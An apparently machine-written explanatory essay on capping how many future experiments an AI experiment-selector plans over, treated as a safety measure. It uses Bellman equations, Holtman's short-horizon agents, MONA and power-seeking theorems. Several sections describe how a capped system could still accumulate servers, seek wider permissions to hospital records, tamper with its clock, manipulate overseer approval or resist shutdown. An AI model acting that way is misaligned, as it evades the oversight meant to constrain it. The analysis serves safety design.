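# Capping the planning horizon of AI systems that choose experiments

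## What a planning-horizon cap is

An AI system that chooses experiments assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, such as where a contaminant enters a river or which of several theories explains a set of measurements. It picks an experiment, uses the result to revise its probabilities, and picks again. A campaign is all the experiments used to answer one question or reach one goal. The planning horizon, written k, is the number of future experiments whose results count when the system scores a possible next experiment. A horizon cap is a fixed upper limit on k, set as a safety measure.

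A planning-horizon cap is a compromise between planning a whole campaign and planning one experiment at a time. A system that plans a whole campaign can work towards a distant result through a long series of steps, and much of the worry about losing control of AI systems concerns long plans. A system that looks only one experiment ahead has little ability to pursue such plans, but it also ignores every experiment whose benefit comes only later. Under a cap of three, the system may look three experiments ahead, and it plans again after each result.

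The mathematics behind the cap is much older than the safety proposal and comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which data to collect. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) trace the field from the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century to current methods that borrow from machine learning. They distinguish feedback, where earlier results shape later choices, from lookahead, where the present choice takes future experiments into account. A batch design fixes every experiment in advance, so it can coordinate them but can't use early results to choose later ones. The usual step-by-step method has feedback but no lookahead. A horizon cap limits how far ahead the system can look and still lets it use earlier results.

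### Scoring a single experiment

Let θ stand for the unknown thing that the campaign is meant to reveal, and let b stand for the system's belief state: its current probabilities over the possible values of θ, together with the experiments open to it. (Huan and colleagues reserve the term for the probabilities and put the rest, such as the present position of a movable sensor, into a separate "physical state". One symbol will do for both.) When the system runs experiment e and observes result y, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

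> p(θ | y, e, b) = p(y | θ, e, b) × p(θ | b) / p(y | e, b)

A hypothesis gains probability if the observed result was more likely under it than under the hypotheses on average, and loses probability if the result was less likely. The revised belief state, b′, is the starting point for the next choice.

To choose before seeing any result, the system needs a forecast of how much it would learn. The standard forecast is the expected information gain:

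> EIG(e, b) = H(b) − E[ H(b′) ]

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities over θ, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a settled question has an entropy of zero. E is an average over the possible results of e, each weighted by the probability the system assigns it. A particular result may increase the system's uncertainty, but the expected uncertainty after the experiment is never higher than the uncertainty before it. The expected reduction in entropy is also called the mutual information between θ and the result.

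*Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) recommends information gain as a general-purpose objective for when nobody has a narrower goal. Someone who only wants a good point estimate might penalise squared error instead. The formula measures only learning, so an experiment's price or danger affects the score only if the designer subtracts it.

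### From one experiment to a campaign

Suppose the campaign allows N experiments. Let V(b, n) be the best total score, on average, that the system can collect from belief state b with n experiments left, and let g(b, e) be the immediate score of experiment e, which for present purposes is its expected information gain. Then

> V(b, n) = max over e of { g(b, e) + E[ V(b′, n − 1) ] }, with V(b, 0) = 0

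This is a Bellman equation, the central tool of dynamic programming, and one solves it backwards from the end. With no experiments left, the remaining score is zero. With one left, the best choice is the experiment with the highest immediate score. With two left, each candidate's value is its immediate score plus the average, over its possible results, of the best score the last experiment could then add. Because the maximum is inside the average, the later choice can depend on the earlier result. A plan is therefore a set of conditional instructions, which Huan and Marzouk call a policy. A fixed list of experiments is a special case.

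The different kinds of selector come out of this one equation, according to the number that goes in for n.

Full-campaign planning sets the horizon to the number of experiments remaining, which starts at N and falls by one after each experiment. Greedy (or myopic) selection always sets it to 1, so the term for the future vanishes and the system picks the experiment with the best immediate score. k-step lookahead sets it to k, or to the number remaining if that is smaller, and so scores each experiment by the best expected result obtainable within k experiments, starting with that one. In receding-horizon selection, the system uses this score to plan k steps, runs only the first experiment, discards the rest of the plan, and plans k steps again from b′. A horizon cap allows this procedure for k up to the limit and forbids longer horizons.

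A designer can reward the system for the information gained from each experiment, or reward it once, at the end, for everything learned during the campaign. Shen and Huan (2021), in *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, prove that a given policy has the same expected total reward either way, so a planner that looks ahead to the end of the campaign can use whichever is more convenient. A capped selector needs the per-experiment reward, because its calculation leaves out any reward that falls beyond its horizon. With k = 3 in a ten-experiment campaign, for example, a reward given only at the end would leave every option with a score of zero until the eighth experiment. Shen and Huan make this point for the greedy case, and it also applies to any k shorter than the campaign.

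Statisticians have long used short horizons for reasons unrelated to safety. The number of possible sequences of experiments and results grows exponentially with the length of the campaign, and Huan and Marzouk judge exact lookahead over several steps impractical when designs and results can vary continuously. Greedy selection is easy to program and does not require knowing the number of experiments in advance. Much of the literature on sequential design uses it for these reasons. A horizon cap turns this computational shortcut into a rule meant to stay in force even when longer plans come to take little computation.

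The condition V(b, 0) = 0 makes the planner ignore everything after the last planned experiment. One can also replace the zero with a terminal value T(b), an estimate of how good it is to arrive in belief state b given everything that might follow. The planner still searches only k steps, but it now accounts for the rest of the campaign through the estimate.

The term "one-step lookahead" can mislead in the design literature. Huan and Marzouk use it for their own method, but add in a footnote that the method is not greedy design. Their planner searches one experiment ahead and then consults an approximate value function, which they fit beforehand by simulating many campaigns and working backwards from the last experiment. If that function were exact, the planner would make the same choices as one that searched the full campaign. Huan and colleagues give the same warning and contrast the method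 with truncating the horizon, which drops the value of every experiment beyond the cut. A horizon cap has to be a truncation in their sense, because a rule that limits k but not T(b) restricts the search without limiting how far ahead the system plans.

### An instrument worth building

A toy case shows what a system gains from each extra step of planning horizon. The system has three rounds to learn a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so there is one bit of information to learn. A weak probe reports the bit correctly about 68% of the time, independently on each use. Its first use yields 0.1 bit of expected information, and later uses yield slightly less. An exact probe reveals the bit with certainty, but it needs an instrument that has not been built yet, and a round spent building yields no information.

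Suppose first that one round of building completes the instrument. A greedy selector compares the 0.1 bit it would gain from the weak probe with the zero it would gain from building, so it probes. It makes the same comparison in the next two rounds. After three weak probes, it has gained about 0.26 bit, and its best guess is right about 76% of the time. A selector with k = 2 compares two weak probes, which together yield about 0.19 bit, with building the instrument and then reading it, which yields the whole bit. It therefore builds, and has two rounds left to read the answer.

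If the instrument instead takes two rounds to build, a selector with k = 2 can plan to finish it but not to use it. Building then has no value within the horizon, so the selector chooses the weak probe again. With k = 3, the sequence build, build, read fits within the horizon, and the selector starts to build.

| Rounds of building needed | k | Best total if it probes first (bits) | Best total if it builds first (bits) | First move |
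|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | Probe |
| One | 2 | 0.19 | 1.00 | Build |
| One | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Two | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | Probe |
| Two | 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | Probe |
| Two | 3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | Build |

In this case, an instrument that takes m rounds to build becomes attractive at k = m + 1. If the horizon is even one step shorter, the selector does not build it at all. The horizon is counted from the present state, so if a technician has already completed half of the two-round instrument, k = 2 is enough to finish it.

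The tie in the third row arises because the selector has a step to spare. It can probe now, build next and still read the bit within its plan, for the same total reward. The delay does no harm in a three-round campaign, but in a longer one the receding horizon moves forward after every round, and a selector that breaks ties in favour of probing could put off building indefinitely. Huan and colleagues mention an optional discount factor, a multiplier below 1 on later rewards. Here even a slight discount breaks the tie in favour of building at once.

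The example also shows that a terminal value can change a selector's choice without changing k. If the terminal value of a selector with k = 1 rates a half-built two-round instrument, with two rounds remaining, at one bit, the value the Bellman equation assigns it, the selector now starts building immediately.

Building the instrument is a capability-building experiment, an action that yields little or no information itself but makes later experiments possible. A cap affects these experiments most, and the theory of how much is lost by using short horizons has a separate theorem about them. Whether an action counts as capability-building depends partly on how the menu divides actions into experiments. If the menu offers "build the instrument and read the bit" as a single experiment, a greedy selector picks it immediately. The horizon k counts menu items regardless of what they contain, so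 a cap means little until someone defines what counts as one experiment.

### Planning horizon, campaign length and training span

People use the word "horizon" for several things, and a limit on one of them need not limit the others.

The planning horizon k is distinct from the campaign length N, which is the number of experiments before the work stops. In the design literature N is usually small because experiments are expensive. Shen and Huan contrast this with reinforcement learning (training by reward), which often deals with tasks that have no end. A full-campaign planner needs N as an input, because the best experiment with one round left may differ from the best with ten left. A receding-horizon selector applies the same k-step rule every time, so it doesn't need N and can run indefinitely. Koen Holtman's short-horizon agent, a formal design from the safety literature, works this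 way.

A "three-experiment limit" could describe two different arrangements. One laboratory might let its system plan everything but switch it off after three experiments. Another might cap the planning horizon at k = 3 and leave the system running for years. Neither system would ever look more than three experiments ahead, but in the second laboratory, instruments, data and any other lasting effects of the experiments would accumulate with no built-in end.

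A long campaign can also make up for a short horizon. In the toy case, a selector with k = 2 never builds the two-round instrument, but after 25 independent weak probes, a majority vote gets the bit right about 97% of the time. The cap only delays the answer here, but it would have kept the selector from finding it if the weak probe had a fixed error that repetition could not average out.

The remaining limit concerns training. Many selectors choose by running a neural network trained to propose experiments, without any explicit search. Shen and Huan's policy network takes in the record of past experiments and results and outputs the next design. To train it, they simulated whole campaigns and adjusted the network's weights to raise the total score over all N experiments, using a second network to predict the score still to come. Huan and colleagues point out that after training, each choice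 takes a single pass through the policy network and no further optimisation.

Such a system searches no steps ahead when it chooses an experiment, so an inspector would find no planning loop. Its proposals still reflect the whole campaign, because training rewarded it for the whole campaign. Its effective horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences influence the choice, is therefore N. Shen and Huan can also produce a greedy version with a small change to the training, in which the predicting network learns only the immediate reward. The policy network can keep the same inputs and outputs. The difference between a short-horizon and a long-horizon selector lies in what training rewarded, and a setting called k in the surrounding software would not reveal it. Such a setting also would not remove long-range behavior that a model had acquired in training, which is the main reason to distinguish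 the span of training reward from the planning horizon.

### Why anyone would limit a system that only picks experiments

One prominent safety proposal relies on something close to the intuition that choosing experiments is harmless compared with trading shares or running a power grid. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the gravest dangers come from AI agents, systems that pursue goals in the world. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances" (the range of actions open to it) to be dangerous. They propose building a system called Scientist AI that has the intelligence but no goals and very few affordances. One part of it generates theories that explain the available data and gives each a probability. Another part answers questions, again with probabilities. It keeps no memory between questions and has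 no lasting goals that could drive long-term plans.

Science needs experiments because observation alone often cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the effect. Someone or something has to decide which experiment to run next, and that decision changes what happens in the world. Choosing experiments is therefore a way of acting, even when other people carry them out.

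Bengio and colleagues describe how Scientist AI would serve research. The system keeps a probability distribution over theories and uses it to propose experiments that are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Since nobody can list every possible experiment, they suggest training a separate generator, called a GFlowNet, to sample experiments with a probability that rises with their information gain. Estimating that gain each time would take a lot of computation, so they would train another network to predict it from synthetic cases. For each case, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory from its current distribution, then an outcome on the assumption that the theory is true. Humans would perform or simulate the proposed experiments. Scientist AI would also screen the generator's proposals for dangerous or unethical experiments.

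As defined above, this is a score with k = 1, because it counts only the gain from one experiment and its outcome, not what the experiment makes possible later. The rule differs from greedy selection only in that the generator samples among good experiments instead of always choosing the best. It would seldom propose building the instrument in the toy example unless someone had defined building it and taking the reading as a single experiment.

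Even so, Bengio and colleagues see a risk that a system designing real experiments to reduce uncertainty might tamper with the sources of its information gain, much as a student might improve a grade by tampering with the marking scheme. They propose excluding such manipulation from the scope of the experiment and having the system reason about a hypothetical world in which its own computations play no part. The time span of the objective may also matter. They write elsewhere that if a question-answering AI maximised the accuracy of its predictions over the long term, good strategies might include making the world more predictable. A system scored only on its next answer would have much less to gain from doing so.

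They list several ways to reduce the risks from AI agents in general, including narrowing an agent's knowledge to a single domain, restricting its actions, putting a trustworthy guardrail over it, and ensuring that it "can only plan over a short horizon", which would make complex and dangerous plans harder to form. They do not apply this last measure to the experiment generator, the part of an otherwise passive system that most resembles an agent. A horizon cap on experiment selection applies it there, while still allowing the generator the few steps of foresight needed to build an instrument.

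## What a cap rules out, and what it leaves in place

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gives a formal design for a short-horizon planner. It proposes making very capable AI systems safer by having them plan in a model of the world that their designers have deliberately made inaccurate. In the first example, the planner has a short horizon because the modelled world ends too early.

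Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. The "learning world" is the environment in which the agent acts. The agent records the results of its actions and uses them to learn a function that predicts the next state. The "planning world" is a projection that the agent recomputes from the current state at every time step, using the learned function. The agent finds the policy that would collect the most reward in the planning world, then takes that policy's first action in the learning world. An ordinary planner makes the projection as accurate as it can and extends it indefinitely. The short time horizon agent stops the projection after N time steps, although it continues to act in the learning world indefinitely. This is receding-horizon selection with k = N and no terminal value.

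Holtman claims that an agent with this design never begins a plan that invests in new capabilities whose payoff comes more than N steps later. This makes oversight simpler, because people who want to know what an action is for need only consider purposes it could serve within N steps. They still have to consider the action's effects over a much longer period, since a released organism, for example, stays in the world after the planning window has closed.

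A cap also makes the reward function easier to write, because a wrong value for something that can happen only in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. But the cap removes correct values too. Suppose a designer includes a penalty for polluting a well, and the pollution takes ten rounds to reach it. The penalty will not affect the choices of a selector with k = 3. To deter such slow damage, the designer has to apply the penalty when the experiment is run.

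The remaining benefit would matter only if people had to fight the agent, because they could then exploit its short horizon. For example, an agent with N = 3 whose operators plan to cut its power ten rounds from now will not prepare for this until the last few rounds.

All of this follows from the definition of the agent, so it holds only as far as a real machine matches that definition. Holtman also lists failures that can affect almost any agent that learns while it acts. The learned function may mispredict the world in a harmful way, or a random exploratory action may do damage. Holtman concludes that no mechanism can provably reduce the risk to zero and that a powerful agent needs several redundant ones.

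### Which variables a system gains by controlling

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the argument more precise in *MONA*. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is a training method from Google DeepMind that scores each action separately, adding its immediate reward to a non-myopic approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be in the long run. Theorem 3.1 identifies the variables over which the system has a control incentive under this scoring, meaning those it could influence to raise its score.

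The proof uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The states of the world form a row, from s_i through s_{i+1} to s_T at the end of the episode, with an arrow from each state to the next. The action a_i has an arrow into s_i, the state it produces. Each state also has an arrow into a reward. The rewards used to score a_i in training are called utility nodes.

In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that in such diagrams with a single decision, the system has a control incentive over a variable X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

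Ordinary reinforcement learning counts every reward from r_i to r_T. For any later step j, there is a path

> a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

so the system has a control incentive over every later state and every later reward. MONA's diagram has only two utility nodes for the present action, and the paths to them are short:

> a_i → s_i → immediate reward
>
> a_i → s_i → approval

The diagram still has an arrow from s_i to s_{i+1}, and the action still affects everything downstream. But no path leads from s_{i+1} to anything that counts toward the system's objective, so the system gains nothing by influencing s_{i+1}. This holds even if the system has an accurate model of how to corrupt a measurement five steps later.

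A capped system still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it receives. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could raise its score by making an overseer believe that a useless action will turn out well. They also stress that the method removes an incentive for multi-step schemes but does not guarantee that a model won't pursue them, since it may have acquired other incentives elsewhere.

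### From one trained action to k planned experiments

Theorem 3.1 concerns a system trained on single actions. Applying it to a selector that searches k experiments ahead requires several changes, one of which weakens the theorem.

The easy change is to count more rewards. With k = 3, the information gains from the next three experiments all become utility nodes. Under the path rule, the selector then has a control incentive over everything that affects those three results, including the equipment that produces them, but not over anything later. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar objective, M-step myopia, which sums the rewards from step i to step i + M and adds an approval score. The reward sum has M + 1 terms, so k = 3 corresponds to M = 2. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) sums over h steps, so h means the same as k, but every term in its sum is an approval score.

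The path rule covers diagrams with one decision, but a three-experiment plan has three. One can treat the whole plan, with its instructions for each possible result, as a single decision made now. This works if the selector evaluates the plan in a truncated planning world like Holtman's, where the second and third experiments are chosen to maximize the same three-experiment total as the first.

The selector will plan again before the second experiment, and the new plan will reach one experiment further. A selector that accurately predicts its own future choices will take this into account. So will a policy trained on k-step rewards, because those rewards depend on what the policy actually did next. Rewards beyond the horizon then affect the present choice indirectly, because they influence what the system will do in round two, which influences what it can learn by round three. Farquhar and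 colleagues point out this coupling for M > 1 and find its effects hard to predict, but they expect them to be milder than those of optimising the whole episode. The clean separation in Theorem 3.1 therefore holds at k = 1, but at larger k it holds only for a selector whose calculation leaves out its own replanning.

Leaving out the replanning also removes a reason for the selector to get rid of its cap. Holtman answers a similar worry about safety interlocks by separating the planning world, which contains the reward function, from the real world, where the agent only carries out the resulting action. The same reasoning applies to k. Giving the system a longer horizon later would not raise its capped score, which counts only the information gained in the next k experiments, and might lower it, because a successor that plans further ahead would use some of those experiments for work whose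 benefits come later.

A terminal value, which estimates the value of what happens after the plan ends, adds a utility node to the end of the plan in the diagram. This gives the selector a control incentive over the estimate and whatever the estimate depends on. MONA's approval is in effect a terminal value supplied by an overseer. An estimate learned from the outcomes of earlier campaigns would bring back long-range incentives.

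The theorem also transfers only if the score is a calculation over the next k results. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) states this condition exactly by defining a class of selectors with horizon d that rank experiments by cost and by the observations reachable within d steps. Future capabilities can affect the ranking only through those observations. A language model that rates proposed experiments from one to ten may fall outside the class, because its ratings may favor acquiring tools in a way that no d-step calculation would.

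### Farsightedness and power

Much of the worry about long plans comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually achieve its final goal better, whatever that goal is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems of this kind. The theorems give only limited support for a horizon cap once their exact conditions are taken into account.

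Turner and colleagues represent farsightedness by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0 the system is greedy, and at γ = 1 only its long-run average reward matters. They define the power of a state s as

> POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the most reward the system could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the system can no longer influence. E averages over the reward functions the system might have. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

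The phrase "tend to" also has a technical meaning. A reward function can be shuffled by changing which states receive which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, it is better than the alternative under at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is worse.

One group of results holds at every discount rate γ, including zero. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and no other action leads to either set, the action with more options tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries hard to satisfy. At γ = 0, "tends to be optimal" may mean only that the two actions tie, because the stronger version of the result requires γ to be strictly between 0 and 1.

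The results that apply to more environments concern γ = 1, where the system maximises its long-run average reward. Such a system tends not to end up in any one particular state where it could stay forever. Shutdown is such a state, and the system could never leave it, so it tends to avoid being shut down. By continuity, an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such systems would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

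Their main example can show how the planning horizon affects shutdown. An agent at a fork can enter a room on the left, enter a slightly more flexible room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A greedy agent compares only the three neighbouring states, so it shuts down with probability 1/3. Working the example out gives about 31% for an agent that adds up two steps of reward and about 24% for one that maximises its long-run average reward. The agent in this example avoids shutdown more often as its horizon grows, but most of the increase comes after the second step.

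The theorems do not cover a cap of k steps, which removes distant rewards entirely instead of shrinking them as a discount does. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away still has about a thousandth of its full weight and could decide the choice if it were large enough, but at k = 3 it has no weight, whatever its size. The theorems also assume that the agent observes the state of its world, but an experiment selector exists because something is hidden. Their results come from counting across shuffled reward functions, while a selector has one specific reward function, its expected information gain. Still, a capped selector is not exempt merely because its plans are too short to be optimal, since *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that do not plan optimally.

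Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems show anything so alarming. He argues that the step from keeping options open to taking resources from people is unsupported. He also changes the example by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Either designers have an easy way to remove the threat, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to whether the agent would resist an ordinary shutdown.

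*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence and finds "something importantly right" in it. It argues that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, and that the idea predicts behavior better when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. A selector choosing among assays has no such chance. If Thorstad is right, the danger a cap protects against has weaker theoretical support, but the cap still reduces discovery just as much.

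The informal argument fits an experiment selector better. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that a long horizon gives a system time to gain and use power, which makes temporary sacrifices worthwhile, such as behaving well until deployment. A short-horizon system is "on a much tighter schedule" and is more likely to give up a form of power once it has finished using it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) adds that a system with a time-limited goal can more easily obtain over 99% of what is available without resorting to destructive measures. Information gain is similar because there is only so much to learn. A selector that expects to learn 0.99 bits of a one-bit answer by ordinary means can expect to gain at most another 0.01 bits from drastic ones.

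Shutdown is a case where k = 1 differs in kind from larger values. If the operators will switch the selector off after the present experiment, the shutdown doesn't lower a greedy selector's score. A selector with k = 3 would lose two rounds of information, so preventing the shutdown has some value. Holtman's stop-button design addresses this by leaving the button's effect out of the planning world. The planner projects that it will carry on even after someone presses the button, so it has no direct reason to guard against a press. Indirect reasons can remain, for example if blocking the button would help the planner coerce people into serving its goal.

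### Harm within the horizon, and drift beyond it

A cap does not prevent harmful actions that serve the system's objective within k experiments. Suppose a campaign is trying to find where a contaminant enters a river. Releasing a large dose of toxic tracer at one suspected inlet may be the most informative experiment. If so, a greedy selector will choose it unless the designer has made the objective penalize poisoning the river. Farquhar and colleagues accept the same limit for MONA, which they present as reducing the problem of multi-step schemes to the easier one of judging single steps. Carlsmith notes that a very capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short span, and that the span one can safely allow depends on what a system can do in it.

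One might still expect that lowering k can never make matters worse. Appendix C.3 of the MONA paper contains a counterexample. An agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, after which three steps of reward follow. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with a total of 91, the best possible. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path, and the same numbers with opposite signs on the lower, would produce this pattern:

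| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

Suppose the upper path is a scheme the designers would want to prevent, and it earns 91 only because the reward function is flawed. A planner with a cap of 1 selects the scheme, one with a cap of 2 avoids it, and a full planner selects it again. Farquhar and colleagues say this is an obstacle to any straightforward proof that short-sighted optimisation excludes a given class of bad strategies. They still expect that a longer horizon generally creates more opportunity for such strategies.

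In the same appendix, they describe how an agent can carry out a scheme longer than its horizon. The agent may complete the preparations because they happen to score well on their own, and the rest of the scheme then fits within the horizon. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate search, because long schemes that look good but are bad are hard to find by accident. That seems fair for schemes that need precise coordination, but it is less reassuring for simple accumulation, where each step resembles the last.

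A cap blocks a project only if it contains a stretch of k or more rounds that yield too little to compete with the alternatives. A project of any length can go ahead if each stage yields enough to compete with them. For example, a greedy selector that can rent an extra server each round will do so if the server improves the analysis slightly and so yields a little more information in that round. If the leases have no end date, the selector will have fifty servers after fifty rounds, although none of its plans contained more than one new server. Similarly, a greedy selector in the earlier toy case would start on the two-round instrument if building the first half gave a slightly better reading than the weak probe.

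Accumulation needs a separate limit, and Holtman's interlocks provide two candidates. One stops the agent after a fixed number of time steps, in case its overseers no longer can. The other stops it when the total reward it expects in its planning world exceeds a set maximum, because that total measures how capable the agent has become of achieving its goals. For an experiment selector, the corresponding warning sign would be a sudden rise in the information it expects from its next k experiments.

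### When one experiment lasts a year

Because k counts experiments regardless of size, a selector with k = 3 plans three days ahead if it chooses among one-day assays, and three years ahead if it chooses among year-long field trials. Farquhar and colleagues treat step size and horizon as closely related choices. They advise keeping each step safely smaller than one in which the system could have an unacceptably dangerous effect, and no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately. They warn that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and it is uncertain how small the steps would have to be.

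Their definition of a step can be used to check whether each experiment on a menu is really a single step. A step ends when the environment returns a reward, or a response that the system could take into account in its next move. By this definition, an automated protocol that measures a sample, adjusts the temperature according to the result and measures again contains at least two steps, even if the menu lists it as one experiment. The check matters most when a selector writes its own experiment descriptions, since it could otherwise bundle several stages into one. A year-long experiment with no intermediate readings would still count as one step, so a cap also needs limits on each experiment's duration and resource use.

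A designer could instead state the horizon in hours, but then the system might interfere with the measurement of time. Carlsmith, crediting the suggestion to Carl Shulman, mentions that an AI might find ways to stop and start its internal clock. Under the path rule behind Theorem 3.1, the selector would have a reason to do this if its actions can affect the clock and the clock determines how many results fall within the window. A path then leads from the actions through the clock to the score, since slowing the clock would let more results count.

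In Holtman's design, the number of steps, N, is a fixed feature of the planning world, and no action in that world can change it. A limit on steps is harder to tamper with than a limit on hours, but it is easier to stretch, because the steps can be made larger. A laboratory could limit both steps and hours and keep the clock out of the system's reach. *Scheming AIs* warns that anyone reassured by a system's limited horizon needs to make sure the limit holds.

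### Wider permissions in place of the instrument

The toy case assumed a harmless instrument. Suppose instead that the exact reading requires administrator access to a hospital's records, and that getting access takes one round and yields no information. The numbers stay the same, so a greedy selector still uses the weak probe and a selector with k = 2 seeks access. If the selector has to win over two officials in successive rounds, k = 2 is too short and k = 3 is enough. The same reasoning applies to seeking a larger allocation of computing power that would let the system decode the answer from data it already has.

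The Bellman equation has no term that distinguishes a microscope from a password, so the value of acquiring either depends on how many rounds it takes and how much information follows within the horizon. A cap that makes a selector safer by stopping it from spending two unproductive rounds on gaining access also limits discovery, because it stops the selector from spending two on building a microscope. This is an inference from two separate results. Holtman points out that a short-horizon agent will not invest in capabilities whose benefits come too late, and *Capability-Gated Planning* shows that for any fixed horizon, some useful chain of construction is one step too long.

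If the inference is right, a cap can block only the dangerous acquisitions where they take more steps than the useful ones. There is no general reason to expect this, since a useful cell line may take months to prepare while a password that gives dangerous access may take one email to get.

However, laboratories can change the number of steps. They could require three separate approvals, a round apart, before the system receives wider permissions. A selector with k = 3 would then assign no value to the first request, as long as a single approval unlocks nothing useful by itself. For instruments that people have judged worthwhile, technicians could do the early stages of construction, which would bring the reading within the horizon. An overseer's approval could also add to the score of a specific purchase, as in MONA. Each of these measures requires someone to decide which acquisitions are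 safe, because no value of k separates safe acquisitions from unsafe ones.

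## What theory says about the discoveries lost

An AI system with a capped planning horizon may learn less from a fixed number of experiments than one that plans the full campaign, or spend more to reach a fixed goal. Proven results range from a guarantee of at least 63% of the best possible total to losses with no limit. The size of the loss depends largely on whether early experiments can make later ones more valuable.

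### When returns diminish

Greedy selection does well if each experiment is worth less the more one already knows. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) formalizes this condition. In one example, a team places sensors one at a time to monitor an area and learns after each placement whether the sensor works. A new sensor adds less coverage when working sensors already cover most of the area.

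Write Δ(e | ψ) for the increase in the total score that the system expects from experiment e, given the results ψ it has so far. Golovin and Krause require two things:

> Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0
>
> Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more

The theory assumes that running an experiment never lowers the expected total, and that no result can raise the expected benefit of an experiment still to be run. The second property is called adaptive submodularity. The theory also assumes that every experiment is available from the start, that running one reveals a fact without changing it, and that the system starts with correct probabilities.

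Under these conditions, a greedy selector that runs ℓ experiments achieves, on average, more than a fraction 1 − e^(−ℓ/N) of what the best possible policy achieves with N. For ℓ = N this is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Running twice as many experiments raises the guarantee to 86%, and three times as many raises it to 95%. These guarantees hold against every possible policy, including a full-campaign planner with unlimited computing power. Planners with realistic computing power have no better guarantee for N experiments, because no efficient algorithm can ensure more than 63% across all such problems (on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP).

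The theorem covers k = 1 but does not automatically extend to receding-horizon selection with k = 2 or 3, where the first experiment of the best short plan may yield little by itself. But a cap is only an upper limit, so a laboratory that believes its experiments have diminishing returns can choose k = 1 and keep the guarantee.

It can also check how much information the cap could lose as the campaign proceeds. Under adaptive submodularity, the next ten experiments together can't be expected to add more than the sum of the ten largest current values of Δ. If each of those values is 0.01 bit, even a perfect planner can expect to gain at most 0.1 bit from the next ten experiments.

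Expected information gain does not always have diminishing returns, even when there is nothing to build. Suppose two sealed boxes each contain a tossed fair coin, and the question is whether the coins show the same face. Opening either box first yields no information about the answer. Opening the other then yields one full bit, so the first result raises the value of the second experiment from zero bits to one. Golovin and Krause exclude such synergies, and their method does not directly cover experiments that change the thing under study. In some problems, a different score does have diminishing returns. When tests rule out hypotheses with certainty, for example, one such score is the total probability of the hypotheses ruled out.

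The theorems also assume that the system's model is right, which tends to make long plans look better than they are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, warn that because models are always wrong in practice, planning too far ahead can make results worse. They also mention a case where feedback has no value. It involves a Gaussian process, a common statistical model of an unknown function. When the model's settings are fixed, the remaining uncertainty depends on where one has measured and not on the readings. The best list of experiments written in advance is then as informative as the best adaptive policy, and people could inspect the entire list before the first experiment.

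### The bound for discounted campaigns

A more general bound does without diminishing returns. It assumes an endless campaign with a discount rate γ, as in the theorems on power-seeking. Let V* be the value of a belief state under the best possible policy, and T the planner's terminal value. A receding-horizon selector then loses at most

> 2γ^k / (1 − γ) × max | V* − T |

where the maximum is over all belief states. The constant comes from *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013), whose error-free term is a sum that works out to this expression. At k = 1 it agrees with the bound for greedy policies that *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) quotes. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves a related bound for planners that work with belief states because part of the world is hidden from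 them. The factor 2 arises because the planner may overrate the option it takes and underrate the one it rejects, and the division by 1 − γ allows for the same mistake in every round.

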